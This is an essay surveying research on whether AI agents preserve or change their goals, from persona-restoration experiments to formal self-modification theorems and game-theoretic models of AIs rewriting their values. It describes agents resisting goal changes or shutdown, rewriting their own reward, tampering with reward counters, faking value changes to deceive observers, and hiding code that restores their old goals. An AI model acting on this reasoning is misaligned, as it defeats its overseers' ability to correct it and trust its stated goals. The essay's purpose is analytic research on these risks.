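In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested whether restoring one part of a language-model agent would restore its behaviour. The agent's behaviour depended on its underlying model, a written description of its character and its stored memories. Under its original description, the agent was supposed to be careful, thorough and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with a description of a concise, decisive agent that avoided caveats. The agent then received repeated messages from users who wanted quick, confident answers, and chose which exchanges to remember. Finally, Tallam restored the original description but left the memories in place.

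Tallam gave the agent five difficult tasks, such as advising on a suspicious payment. A second model scored the answers from 1 to 7 for how decisive they were and how well they fitted the agent's current description.

| Description | Memories | Decisive style | Fit with current description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | Kept | 7.0 | 7.0 |
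| Original, restored | Kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The edit raised the score for decisive style by 5 points, and 3.4 of those points, or 68%, remained after the original description was restored. Tallam calls this a ratchet because restoring the description is less effective once the edit has affected what the agent remembers.

The experiment is small, with five tasks, one family of models and another model as the only judge. It also doesn't show that the edited description caused what remained, because Tallam never let an agent with the original description gather the same memories. Some users had asked the agent outright to remember that speed mattered more than completeness, and an agent that had always been careful might have followed those requests too.

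A second experiment used two small models from different companies, ten tasks and 240 answers. The memories were 50 short questions and answers about technical subjects, which Tallam had written in advance. Tallam measured how far each answer was, in wording and in meaning, from the same model's answer under the original conditions, rather than using a judge. For one model, the answers after the restoration were on average 78% as far in meaning from the originals as the answers with both the edit and the memories. For the other model, the figure was 80%.

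These figures are hard to interpret, because an answer can differ greatly from the original without resembling the edited agent's. One model's answers averaged 1,580 characters under the original conditions and 575 after the restoration, perhaps because the model was imitating the short answers in its memory. Tallam acknowledges that the experiment can't separate lasting effects of the edit from the effects of giving the model any extra text.

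Tallam also points out that restoring the description and clearing the memories would give these models exactly the same input as at the start. This would undo every change, because neither experiment altered the models' weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. But the agent would also lose anything useful it had learned. Tallam expects changes to weights to be much harder to inspect and reverse.

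## Why agents that plan ahead tend to keep their goals

Gandhi refused the full murder pill because he used his existing values to judge what he would do after taking it. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that almost any sufficiently advanced AI system would protect its goals for the same reason. An agent that rewrites its goals changes everything it will do from then on. It can judge the rewrite only by its present goals, and a future self that pursues something else will usually serve those goals less well.

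In a talk about the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to adopt the goal of burning them. It would then act directly against what it used to want. In Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), someone wants a chess robot to care about checkers as well. The robot resists even this milder change, because it would then play less chess.

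Bostrom makes the same argument but limits it to final goals. A chess program, for example, drops the subgoal of capturing a queen as soon as it finds a quicker way to win. Bostrom also thinks that keeping its goals may matter more to a software agent than its own survival. A program whose goal is to win at chess has no reason to resist being replaced by a stronger program with the same goal.

Omohundro calls goal preservation, an agent's protection of its own goals, a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless something counteracts it. Bostrom finds the word misleading because people can have good instrumental reasons to do something, such as filling in their tax returns, without feeling any drive to do it.

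Let u₀ again be the agent's present utility function and v a possible replacement. The informal argument is that

E[u₀ | the agent later maximizes u₀] ≥ E[u₀ | the agent later maximizes v]

This is nearly true by definition, since an agent that tries to get as much u₀ as possible should get at least as much of it as one that tries to get something else. But it assumes that replacing the goal affects the world only through the agent's later choices.

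### A model in which an action can change the goal

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into a theorem and examined when it fails. In their model, an agent and its environment take turns. At step t, the agent chooses a pair

(aₜ, uₜ₊₁)

where aₜ is an ordinary action, such as a chess move, and uₜ₊₁ is the utility function the agent will use at the next step. It keeps its goal by setting uₜ₊₁ equal to uₜ. The environment then responds with an observation eₜ. As in the model by Tětek and colleagues, each step is worth between 0 and 1, so an agent with discount factor γ can get at most 1/(1 − γ) in total.

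In a second version, the agent directly chooses its next policy. This version also covers accidents, such as a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. Ordinary learning doesn't count as a change of policy. A program that plays better after a hundred games may have followed the same policy throughout, if that policy specified from the start how to use experience.

The agent can make any change to itself at any time, which gives it far more freedom than a real system would have. Everitt and colleagues exaggerate this freedom on purpose, because they expect that if this agent leaves its goal alone, one with fewer opportunities to change itself will too.

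### Three ways to value the future

Whether the agent leaves its goal alone depends on how it evaluates its options. Let hₖ be the history of ordinary actions and observations up to step k, without any record of changes to the agent, and let π be its present policy. Everitt and colleagues compare agents that maximize three different quantities, where each sum runs over all steps k from t onwards:

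Hedonistic: E[Σₖ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₖ₊₁(hₖ)], if π chooses every later action

Ignorant: E[Σₖ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(hₖ)], if π chooses every later action

Realistic: E[Σₖ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(hₖ)], if each later policy chooses its own action

A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but overlooks how changing itself will affect its behaviour, much as Strotz's naive planner assumes he will follow his plan. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function but correctly predicts what its changed self would do, so it applies the current-values test to every change.

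Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each. Write H(π) for the hedonistic value of following policy π. Let π′ be a policy that always sets the next utility function to "always 1", which gives full marks to every history. Then for any policy π,

H(π) ≤ H(π′) = 1/(1 − γ)

Every step under π′ is worth 1, the maximum possible, so a hedonistic agent can't do better than to rewrite its goal. This is true even if the agent correctly predicts its later behaviour.

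For the ignorant agent, let I(π) be the ignorant value of π, and let σ be a policy that takes the same ordinary actions as π but makes a different change to the agent at some step. Then

I(σ) = I(π)

The change makes no difference to the observations the agent expects, the actions it thinks it will take or the utility function it scores them by. (The theorem considers only policies that ignore past changes when choosing what to do.) The agent is therefore indifferent between harmless and disastrous changes and may make a disastrous one by accident.

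For the realistic agent, let R₁(h, a) be the realistic value, by the original utility function u₁, of choosing a after history h. Here a includes any change the agent makes to itself. If the first policy π₁ is optimal, then at every step t and after every history h that actually occurs,

R₁(h, πₜ(h)) = R₁(h, π₁(h))

So however the agent has modified itself, its next choice is exactly as good by the original goal as the one its original policy would have made. The theorem allows harmless changes, such as rewriting code to run faster. It also allows bad rules for situations that will never arise. For example, a chess agent might adopt a terrible strategy for positions where it has given away its queen, provided it never gives away its queen.

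### The chess player

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the theorems with an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. It receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and its utility function is the reward it has just received. It then discovers a bug that lets it reset its utility function to "always 1" by typing a command instead of a move.

Let γ be 0.9, and count utility from the first step after the agent decides. If it keeps its goal, it earns 0.6 a step, for a total of

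0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6

If the agent rewrites its goal, the new utility function gives each of the ten steps a value of 1, for a total of 10. But the agent then has no reason to prefer one move over another. Suppose the moves it makes would earn only 0.1 a step by the original goal, for a total of 1.

| Agent | Value it expects from keeping the goal | Value it expects from rewriting it | What it does | Result by the original goal |
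|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Rewrites the goal | 1 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either | 6 or 1 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps the goal | 6 |

The ignorant agent expects 6 from rewriting because it wrongly assumes it would go on playing well. The hedonistic agent correctly expects a score of 10 by the utility function it would then have. It resembles the activist in the Stoic objection, who could count an oppressive society as a success by learning to admire it. An agent that used Pettigrew's weighted average, with a weight of w on its present goal, would value rewriting at w + 10(1 − w), so it would rewrite whenever w was below 4/9.

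The hedonistic agent's next actions are less certain. Everitt and colleagues think that in the worst case it cares only about surviving to enjoy its new utility, which could make it hard to stop. It might just as easily not care whether anyone shuts it down.

The realistic agent may still disappoint its designers. Its goal is to receive rewards, so it could leave its utility function alone and tamper with the chess program until the program sends a reward of 1 for every move. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only changes to the agent. Omohundro makes a similar point about a robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If the robot's goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can increase the number without playing.

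### Why the realistic agent keeps its goal

The proof for realistic agents goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent's policy is still optimal by u₁. It has chosen an ordinary action a and now has to choose the policy it will use next. One candidate, σ, would act badly by u₁ after some possible observation e′. Another is the original policy π₁. By u₁, the two choices are worth

With σ: E[u₁(h, a, e) + γ × (what σ earns after e)]

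With π₁: E[u₁(h, a, e) + γ × (what π₁ earns after e)]

The first term is the same in both lines because the agent takes the same action whichever policy it chooses. Each observation e is equally likely in both. After every observation, π₁ is worth at least as much as σ, and after e′ it is worth more. The agent gives every observation positive probability, so π₁ has the higher expected value, and an optimal policy never selects σ. The next policy is therefore also optimal by u₁, and the same reasoning applies at the step after that.

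Suppose σ plays perfectly except after one rare reply by the opponent, which has a probability of 1%. After that reply, it earns 1 instead of 6. Leaving out the discount for one step of delay, σ is worth

0.99 × 6 + 0.01 × 1 = 5.95

so a perfect optimizer rejects it in favour of π₁, which is worth 6. But an agent that optimized only to within 0.1 might accept it, and errors of this kind are how the declines that Tětek and colleagues describe can begin.

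Everitt and colleagues say it is nearly a tautology that realistic agents perform well by the standard of their original goal, since they maximize it. The theorem extends this result to their successors, after any number of self-modifications.

### What Hibbard had already shown

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, reached a similar conclusion while studying agents that might deceive themselves. In one example, an agent earns utility by predicting a variable in its environment and can replace its own observations with false ones. It can earn an average of 0.875 per step while it watches the variable. With false observations it can only guess, which earns an average of 0.5, so it keeps watching. This raises the question of whether the agent might first change its utility function to one that false observations would satisfy.

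Hibbard's Proposition 4 implies that an agent won't switch to another policy if it chooses both its action and its next policy by its present utility function. For a switch to be strictly better, the new policy would have to do better after some observation. This is impossible because the agent's current policy already makes the best available choice after every observation.

Hibbard assumes that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement, reasoning that any other change would be wasted effort. Hibbard proves that at least one optimal policy makes no self-modifications. Everitt and colleagues drop Hibbard's assumption and prove that every optimal policy is harmless, even if the agent breaks ties at random. They consider this more useful for safety because it rules out bad outcomes, rather than showing only that a good one is possible.

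The ignorant chess player expects 6 whether or not it rewrites its goal, so it would keep the goal only because Hibbard's rule breaks ties in favour of leaving things as they are. Without that rule, it might keep the goal or rewrite it.

Hibbard also explains why an agent that protects its goals can still improve its beliefs. The agent can judge a new utility function by predicting how much utility, by its current standards, adopting it would produce, but it can't use its old model of the world to judge a new one this way, because according to the old model, the old model's predictions will always come true. Instead, it has to check both models against what it has already observed. Hibbard's agent has this procedure for learning from the past built in from the start, so it can improve its beliefs without modifying itself.

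### Where changing goals can pay

In the proof for realistic agents, the same observations were equally likely under both policies. Everitt and colleagues assume this. They call a function modification-independent if it gives the same result for any two histories that differ only in the changes an agent has made to itself. They require it of the agent's utility functions and of its beliefs about the environment, so that

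P(eₜ | h, aₜ, uₜ₊₁) = P(eₜ | h, aₜ)

In other words, the environment responds to what the agent does in the world and never to what it wants.

Suppose instead that a tournament organizer can inspect the chess player's code and admits only players who value good sportsmanship for its own sake. With this value, the agent would sometimes pass up an unsporting win. Measured by its original goal, it would earn 0.5 a step against its present opponents, or 5 in all, and 0.7 a step in the tournament, or 7 in all. A realistic agent changes its goal, because 7 is more than the 6 it gets by keeping it. It still reasons in the same way, but the two options no longer lead to the same observations, so a successor that pursues the original goal less faithfully can still score higher on that goal.

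The assumption about utility functions can also fail. Omohundro gives the odd example of an agent that wants its stored utility function to equal zero for as long as possible, so its best plan is to overwrite the function. A more familiar example is the woman who wants to love a child for the child's own sake. She doesn't value a life in which she loves the child the same as one in which she behaves like a loving parent but feels no love, though a modification-independent utility function would have to rate the two equally.

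If both assumptions hold, an agent never needs new values to reach its target worlds. Everitt and colleagues show this in an appendix by matching every self-modifying policy with one that takes the same actions but leaves the agent unchanged. Because the environment responds only to actions, both policies lead to the same histories with the same probabilities, and a modification-independent utility function gives those histories the same score. An agent can face a choice between its values and its target worlds only if the environment responds to something besides its actions, or if the agent cares which goals it has.

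Even when the assumption fails, an agent doesn't always have to change what it wants. Parfit's driver violates the assumption because he responds to what the traveller would later do in the city, but she can satisfy him with a commitment. MacIntosh's neighbour with the marbles rewards the desire itself, so a commitment isn't enough.

Others have recognized similar limits. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) makes an exception to goal preservation for cases where other agents respond to an agent's goals. For example, an agent might gain by coming to value honouring contracts. Bostrom lists several more exceptions. Hibbard assumes that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program. The organizer's inspection would violate this assumption by reading the program. The assumption also excludes changes made by someone else, which Everitt and colleagues leave out too. Some proofs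 in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) apply only to "basic" goals, which place no final value on which goal the agent has. This restriction is close to the assumption about utility functions.

### Unknown effects and unclear goals

The theorem also assumes that the agent knows how each change would affect it. Everitt and colleagues say that a more applicable theory would let it learn this. Until it has learned, even a realistic agent may sensibly risk its goal. Suppose a software update would raise the chess player's earnings from 0.6 to 0.65 a step, but has a chance p of corrupting its goal so that it earns only 0.1. The agent should install it when

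6.5(1 − p) + 1p > 6

which means that p has to be below 1/11, or about 9%. An agent that accepted many such updates could easily lose its goal, although each one was a good bet when it accepted it. Omohundro expects advanced systems to study their own workings closely before modifying themselves, which would reduce the risk.

An agent can also keep its goal but lose some of its ability to learn. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes how a change that improves an agent's expected performance may also damage its ability to learn from later corrections, particularly if the agent can expand its own capacity without limit. The agent would still want the same things but might no longer notice that it was pursuing them badly. Designers sometimes make an agent try random actions so that it doesn't get stuck with a false picture of the world. Everitt and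 colleagues warn that these actions usually lower the agent's expected utility, so a realistic agent may remove the code that makes it explore.

Another assumption is that the agent has a definite utility function to preserve. Omohundro argues that self-improving systems will come to have one, because inconsistent preferences are wasteful. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep travelling in a circle without ending up better off. But Bostrom, discussing a similar argument about inconsistent probabilities, observes that an agent loses little by having them if it never meets a clever bookmaker. An agent may therefore have no strong reason to make its preferences consistent, and it may have several ways of doing so.

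The informal argument is harder to apply to an agent with several goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that what helps an agent achieve one of its final goals may not help it achieve its goals as a whole. The paper is about self-preservation, but the same issue arises for goal preservation. A robot that wants to win at chess and to please its owner might serve its goals best overall by caring less about chess, if its owner would like that. The theorem avoids this problem because u₁ covers everything the agent cares about. The robot can play less chess without changing its goals if the owner responds only to how much it plays, but if he wants it to care less, the environment is no longer modification-independent.

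### Whether it is irrational to give up a goal

All these objections accept that a rational agent has some reason to keep its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep them. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing ends for good reasons. The usual argument for goal preservation relies only on means-rationality. But they argue that abandoning a goal is never a failure to take the means to a goal the agent has. The agent may do everything the goal requires before the change, and afterwards it no longer has that goal.

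This fits a common account of instrumental rationality, sometimes called the wide-scope view. Under this view, the mistake is to have an end, believe that some means is necessary for it, and not intend to take it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* explains that such a person can become coherent either by dropping the end or by intending the means. Some philosophers object that the view treats these and other ways of becoming coherent as equally rational.

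In a discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* on the forum LessWrong, one critic adapted the paper's example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She doesn't press it, so the wall stays unfinished. Southan and colleagues would say she was never irrational. The critic thinks she was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall and knew she would get one only if she went on wanting it.

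The critic is right if rationality means maximizing expected utility by present values. If a blue wall is worth 1 to Marian, pressing the button is worth 1 and not pressing it is worth 0, whatever she will want on the second day. Southan and colleagues answer that means-rationality allows people to set themselves up to fail at a goal they will no longer have by then. That is true if means-rationality requires only that people's intentions fit together at each moment, but an agent that maximizes expected utility must meet a stricter standard.

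An agent can give up some goals without losing anything. In another example from the discussion, Ronya wants to eat cake whenever someone offers it, but she gives up this goal on Monday night and declines a slice on Tuesday. Many people want cake only for as long as they feel like eating it, so Ronya may have lost nothing. But a utility function that counts a missed slice as a loss only while she still wants cake depends on which goals she has, so it is not modification-independent and the theorem does not apply to it. Marian's wish for a blue wall does not depend on her continuing to have it.

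Other critics said the paper's argument fits only very short-sighted agents. In the model by Everitt and colleagues, a change of goal affects behaviour from the next step onwards, so an agent that cared only about the present step would have no reason to prevent it. An agent that looks two steps ahead usually has a reason. Southan replied that the argument doesn't depend on short-sightedness and doesn't predict what any agent will do. The argument also isn't about hedonistic agents, and it accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it.

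One commenter then restated the case for goal preservation without appealing to rationality. AI systems may judge the future by the values they have now because humans do roughly this, and because nobody knows how to build very useful systems that don't. An agent that instead judged each moment by the values it held at that moment would have a hedonistic value function, and would give itself easier goals. Southan found the restated argument plausible, but noted that it depends on how people build AI systems and so might not apply to a very alien mind. The 2016 theorems support both the commenter's argument and Southan's caveat, since a hedonistic agent and a realistic agent can be equally good at maximizing even though the first would change its goals and the second would keep them.

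An agent's reason to keep its goals may also be weak. Gallow finds in *Instrumental Divergence* that instrumental rationality gives even agents with randomly selected desires some bias towards preserving those desires. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which is about human power to override an AI system, concedes that an argument showing the direction of a motive but not its size establishes an incentive but can't be used to predict behaviour. Suppose a fault in the chess player's code will slowly change its goal, losing it 0.1 units by its present values. If finding the fault would take time worth 0.2 units, the player should let its goal change.

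### Whether first goals survive reflection

The theorem assumes an agent that already has a utility function and judges every change by it. A real system may begin with a jumble of impulses and settle on stable goals only after reflection. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that such a system will probably change a good deal before it settles and stops changing.

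Yudkowsky and Soares compare an AI that makes bad predictions with one that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. The first will want to correct itself, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with accurate predictions. The second has no such reason to change its goal, because it sees that keeping the goal leads to the giant cheesecakes it wants. It may understand that its designers wanted something else and still not regard this as a fault. Similarly, people know that natural selection shaped them to spread their genes, but most would rather raise a few children they love than spend their lives donating to sperm banks.

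Before an AI reaches this state, it has to decide which of its impulses to keep, and its other impulses affect the decision. An AI might start out curious because curiosity helped it learn, then find that it can calculate which experiments are worth doing. If it doesn't value curiosity for its own sake, it may remove the impulse as obsolete. Yudkowsky and Soares think any small beginnings of kindness could disappear in the same way. They also expect the outcome to depend on accidents. They know several people who trace their whole outlook to one thought on a particular day at about age six, and who doubt they would have had it later.

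The claim that an agent keeps its first goals is harder to apply when the agent doesn't clearly separate means from ends. If the curious AI valued curiosity only as a means, removing it passes the current-values test, but if it also valued curiosity a little for its own sake, removing it replaces one of its values. Yudkowsky and Soares think that human minds often blur this distinction. Someone may first drive a certain route only to buy groceries, and after a hundred trips feel sad to move away from it. If an artificial mind were as untidy, there might be no fact about which of its goals came first, and so no definite set of first goals for the theorem to apply to.

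## When other agents reward a change of goals

The proof that a realistic agent keeps its goal assumes that the world responds only to what the agent does. Other agents can violate this assumption in many ways, as the tournament organizer did by admitting only sportsmanlike chess players. Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent may change its own final goals. Omohundro's 2008 paper had already described all but the second in this table.

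| Situation | Example |
|---|---|
| Others use the agent's goals to predict its conduct | To win deals, an agent comes to value honouring its commitments for their own sake, and lets its partners check |
| Others care which goals it has | A patron will support a robot only if it loves opera, so it comes to love opera |
| The agent cares which goals it has | An agent wants to be compassionate and gives itself that motive |
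| A goal takes up too much memory or computation | An agent wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false, and deletes the irrelevant half once it has a proof |

In the last situation, the agent compares the expected value of keeping part of a goal with the resources needed to store it. If that part has one chance in a thousand of ever mattering, and would then make a difference of 100 units, keeping it is worth 0.1 units. The agent should delete it if storing it uses more than 0.1 units.

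In a later essay, Omohundro adds cases in which an agent accepts new goals because the alternative is worse. A very poor system might accept payment from a marketer to start valuing sales of the marketer's products. A criminal system might avoid prison by agreeing to value obeying the law. A defeated military system would rather keep some of its original goals than be destroyed. Suppose it could achieve 5 units of its original goal if the victor altered it, and none if the victor destroyed it. By its present values, it should accept the alteration. But if refusing gave it a one-in-ten chance of escaping and achieving 100 units, it should refuse, because it would then achieve 10 units on average.

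### Making a promise believable

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, examine how an AI could gain by changing its goals where others can see. They give three conditions that should account for most such changes:

1. The AI expects to do better, by its old utility function, if it changes.
2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
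3. Other agents can observe at least part of its utility function.

The first condition is enough by itself, but it will usually hold only if the other two do. It can also seem contradictory, because if an agent with different goals would behave in a way that scores higher on the AI's current goals, the AI could apparently copy that behaviour and keep its goals. Miller and colleagues answer with the example of a villain who owns a brain scanner and will destroy everything the AI values unless it changes its utility function. The AI can't copy the highest-scoring behaviour and keep its goals in this case, because that behaviour includes changing them. The example applies MacIntosh's argument to machines.

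The main example is a game between an AI and a woman called Alice. She plays Nice or Mean, and the AI then decides whether to reward her. Suppose the AI gains 10 units if she plays Nice and gives up 3 if it rewards her. The AI promises the reward, but once Alice has played Nice, it would do better to keep the 3 units. Alice foresees this and plays Mean. If the AI first changes its goals so that it would rather give up 3 units than break its word, and Alice can see that it has, she plays Nice and gets her reward.

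| What the AI does | What Alice does | Result by the AI's old goals |
|---|---|---|
| Promises a reward and keeps its goals | Plays Mean | 0 |
| Visibly comes to value keeping its promise | Plays Nice | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Visibly comes to want to punish Mean players | Plays Nice | 10 |

An AI that can rewrite its goals may gain more by becoming vindictive than by becoming honest, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. In either case, it needs new goals only if it has no other way to commit itself. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests one such way, which is that AI agents could themselves serve as commitment devices.

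If the AI expects to deal with many people, concern for its reputation may be enough to make it keep its word. But Miller and colleagues point out that the power to rewrite its goals weakens this incentive. The AI could cheat Alice, then make itself honest the next day and win back everyone's trust, so it has less to lose by cheating her. It will also look suspicious if it can make itself honest but doesn't, like a defendant who declines a spell that would compel him to tell the truth.

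Complete honesty could still be a mistake. In another of their examples, an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and raids the surrounding fields if he can't tell which it is. An AI that can't lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever it is, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. If destruction is a loss of 10 and a raid is a loss of 2, the honest AI loses 5 on average, while a known liar loses only 2. The AI should therefore change only as much as the deal with Alice requires, as MacIntosh's leader should.

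### How well others can see the change

Suppose Alice notices the new goal with probability d, and plays Mean if she notices nothing. The change is worth 7d by the old goals, or 3.5 if she notices half the time. If the new goal also does 2 units of damage elsewhere, for example by making the AI too honest about its castles, the change is worth 7d − 2, which is a gain only if d is above two-sevenths, or about 29%.

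The AI could also pretend to have changed its goals. Suppose Alice judges correctly with probability d whether they have changed. If the AI pretends, it fools her with probability 1 − d, and then gets 10 units without changing its goals.

| Chance that Alice judges correctly | Really changing | Pretending |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 6.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 |

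Really changing is better when 7d > 10(1 − d), so d must be above 10/17, or about 59%. If Alice knows that she judges less accurately than this, she has good reason to doubt any change she seems to see, and even a sincere AI may gain nothing.

An AI that wants others to trust it therefore has a reason to make its goals easy to read. It could publish its code, or rewrite the code so that outsiders can understand it. A group of AIs that wanted to keep their other secrets could all let a program inspect them and report only their utility functions. Miller and colleagues add that an AI's behavior will reveal part of what it wants anyway, especially to observers as intelligent as it is.

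It is harder to show that a change will last. An AI could really adopt new goals but first hide a virus that later restores the old ones. In the story that opens the paper, an AI that wants only paperclips fears that its programmers will switch it off. It gives half the weight in its utility function to their wishes, and later a third each to paperclips, its programmers and the rest of humanity. When it becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. But it knows that its earlier self had a motive to plant such a virus and could have altered its memories, so it uses a lot of computing power searching for one. Judged by the old goals, these precautions are a further drawback of changing. Outsiders have the same fear, so the change also wins less of their trust.

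### Trading goals

The gains are larger when two agents would each be better at serving the other's goal. A commenter on erratio's post about Gandhi imagines Alex, who has a talent for painting but cares how much good music people compose, and Beth, who has a talent for composing but cares about paintings. The commenter concludes that they would want to trade final values.

Suppose each can produce ten works a year in the art they are good at and two in the other. If they keep their values, Alex writes two pieces of music and Beth paints two pictures. If they trade, Alex paints ten pictures and Beth writes ten pieces.

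| Who changes | Music (Alex's old goal) | Paintings (Beth's old goal) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |
| Only Alex | 0 | 12 |
| Only Beth | 12 | 0 |

By the current-values test, each agent gains 8 from the trade. But each would gain more if only the other changed, and an agent that changes alone loses everything. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both have a reason to cheat even though both prefer an honest trade to no trade. They need to change at the same moment, or each needs to check that the other's change will take effect.

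Alex and Beth could also keep their values and sign a contract to do each other's work. By their present values, the contract is as good as trading values if they can enforce it. But Alex would still want to compose, so Beth would have to check every year that Alex was not neglecting the painting. After a trade, neither would need watching. Alex would want paintings and be well suited to making them, and would lose all ten paintings by changing back alone.

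### Merging goals

Agents can also share a goal. *Values handshakes*, an entry on the forum GreaterWrong, quotes a story by Scott Alexander in which humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens build one that wants thumbtacks. If the two AIs fight when they meet, each risks destruction, both waste resources on weapons, and even the winner may be badly weakened.

Suppose a paperclip AI and a rival that values a different object could fight over 100 units of metal, with one unit needed per object. War would destroy 40 units, and each AI has an even chance of winning the rest, so each expects ½ × 60 = 30 of its favourite objects from fighting. If they instead adopt one compromise goal and make 50 of each object, both gain 20 by their present values. If the paperclip AI had a 70% chance of winning, it would expect 42 from war and its rival 18, so both would gain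 from any merger that gave paperclips between 42 and 82 units of metal.

A compromise that gives two goals equal weight can still leave one of them with nothing. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI that both adopt a utility function giving half the weight to each object. If the metal can make either 100 paperclips or 90 thumbtacks, dividing it evenly scores ½ × 50 + ½ × 45 = 47.5, while making only paperclips scores 50. Both AIs would therefore stop making thumbtacks, although the thumbtack AI could have expected 27 by going to war. A utility function that multiplied the number of paperclips by the number of thumbtacks, as in the Nash bargaining solution, would divide the metal evenly.

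A merger can also go wrong later. In the paper's example, the two merged AIs meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Suppose war would leave them with 20 of each object, and giving in would produce 90 thumbtacks and no paperclips. By their half-and-half goal, war scores 20 and giving in scores 45, so they adopt the third AI's goals. The first AI began by wanting only paperclips and now wants to get rid of them, even though it accepted both changes willingly and each passed the current-values test at the time.

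Miller and colleagues suggest that the AI should have protected itself at the first merger. When it took on its new goal, it could also have acquired a strong dislike of any later change that would be worse by the standard of its original goal. It would then have refused the third AI's terms, because refusing would have led to 20 paperclips and accepting to none. The multiplied goal would also have protected it here, because any outcome without paperclips scores zero. The AI's partners may tolerate such a safeguard, but they will distrust one that makes the new goals easy to erase.

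Mergers can also help a goal survive. The paperclip AI gives less weight to paperclips only because another agent gives them more. Miller and colleagues call this "conservation of preferences", and they admit it goes somewhat against the rest of their argument.

### What hard competition leaves

How far an AI should change its goals depends on how much it needs other agents. Miller and colleagues think an AI far more powerful than everyone else has no reason to change, because it doesn't need to care how others treat it. An AI with a few powerful rivals will probably make some changes, and a more intelligent AI will see more changes worth making.

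The second case bears on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Miller and colleagues reject only a strong version of the thesis, that this is true in every environment. If intelligent agents with rivals tend to revise certain goals, they won't keep those goals for long. An intelligent agent could still start with them, or keep them somewhere it had no rivals.

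The third environment is intense competition, which has four defining features. Many AIs need the same limited resources to survive, falling slightly behind one's neighbours is fatal, all have the same technology, and the AIs do not agree to compete less. Each day the AIs meet in random pairs to play a game. They can cooperate reliably only by showing each other that their utility functions favour cooperation. Each AI devotes a share p of its utility function to influencing others in this way, and a higher p earns it more resources.

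Suppose everyone starts with p at 0.5, and then an AI's neighbours move to 0.52. If the AI stays at 0.5, it dies and can do nothing more for its original goal. If it follows them, it survives and can still give that goal a weight of 0.48. The same reasoning applies at 0.9 and at 0.98, because a small weight is better than none. In the end, the AIs' positions relative to one another are the same as at the start, but they give almost no weight to their original goals.

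One example used to teach the idea is a starving city where Lord Voldemort offers to free 70% of the people from hunger forever, choosing those who mutilate themselves most. Nearly everyone ends up dead or close to death, because if the survivors were much better off than the dead, someone in the losing 30% would have mutilated themselves more.

Gandhi's original self would have stopped after five pills, but the original AI would approve of every step, given what its rivals are doing. A clause against changes that are worse by the original goal therefore doesn't prevent the gradual shift away from that goal, though Miller and colleagues think it would probably keep the goal's weight from reaching zero. In their story, the AI ends up giving paperclips only a small percentage of its weight, but it controls so much that the resources it spends on them could have given trillions of people long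 and happy lives.

They are less sure that all the survivors would end up with the same goals. The January 2020 preprint of the paper stated flatly that AIs under such pressure would abandon almost their entire utility functions. The published version says they would do so under certain plausible conditions, and stresses that they may not converge on a single utility function. The best goals to have may depend on which goals others have.

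Their negotiation example can be extended to show this. Two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that can't bear to accept less than $80 will get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but two such agents get nothing. Suppose two ordinary agents split the money evenly, and let x be the share of stubborn agents in the population. A stubborn agent expects 80(1 − x) dollars, and an ordinary one expects 50(1 − x) + 20x. Stubborn agents expect more than ordinary ones until x reaches 0.6, where the two kinds coexist. Everyone then expects $32, down from $50 when all agents were ordinary, even though each agent that became stubborn did so because it could expect more money.

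### Ways out of the competition

This result requires all four features, and any of them might fail. An AI with better technology than its neighbours, or with territory it can defend easily, can keep goals that bring in no resources. The number of rivals may also matter. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Liam Patell used evolutionary game theory to argue that under some conditions, such as when there are only two states, competition between states can settle into patterns that preserve their citizens' welfare.

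The AIs might also agree on a limit. If none of them let p rise above 0.5, they could all keep half the weight on their original goals and be no worse off against one another. The competition depends on the AIs being able to read each other's utility functions, so they should be able to catch many cheats. But Miller and colleagues note that an AI might win one neighbour's favour by lowering the weight on its original goal in a way that only that neighbour could see. They leave open whether the AIs could make such an agreement last.

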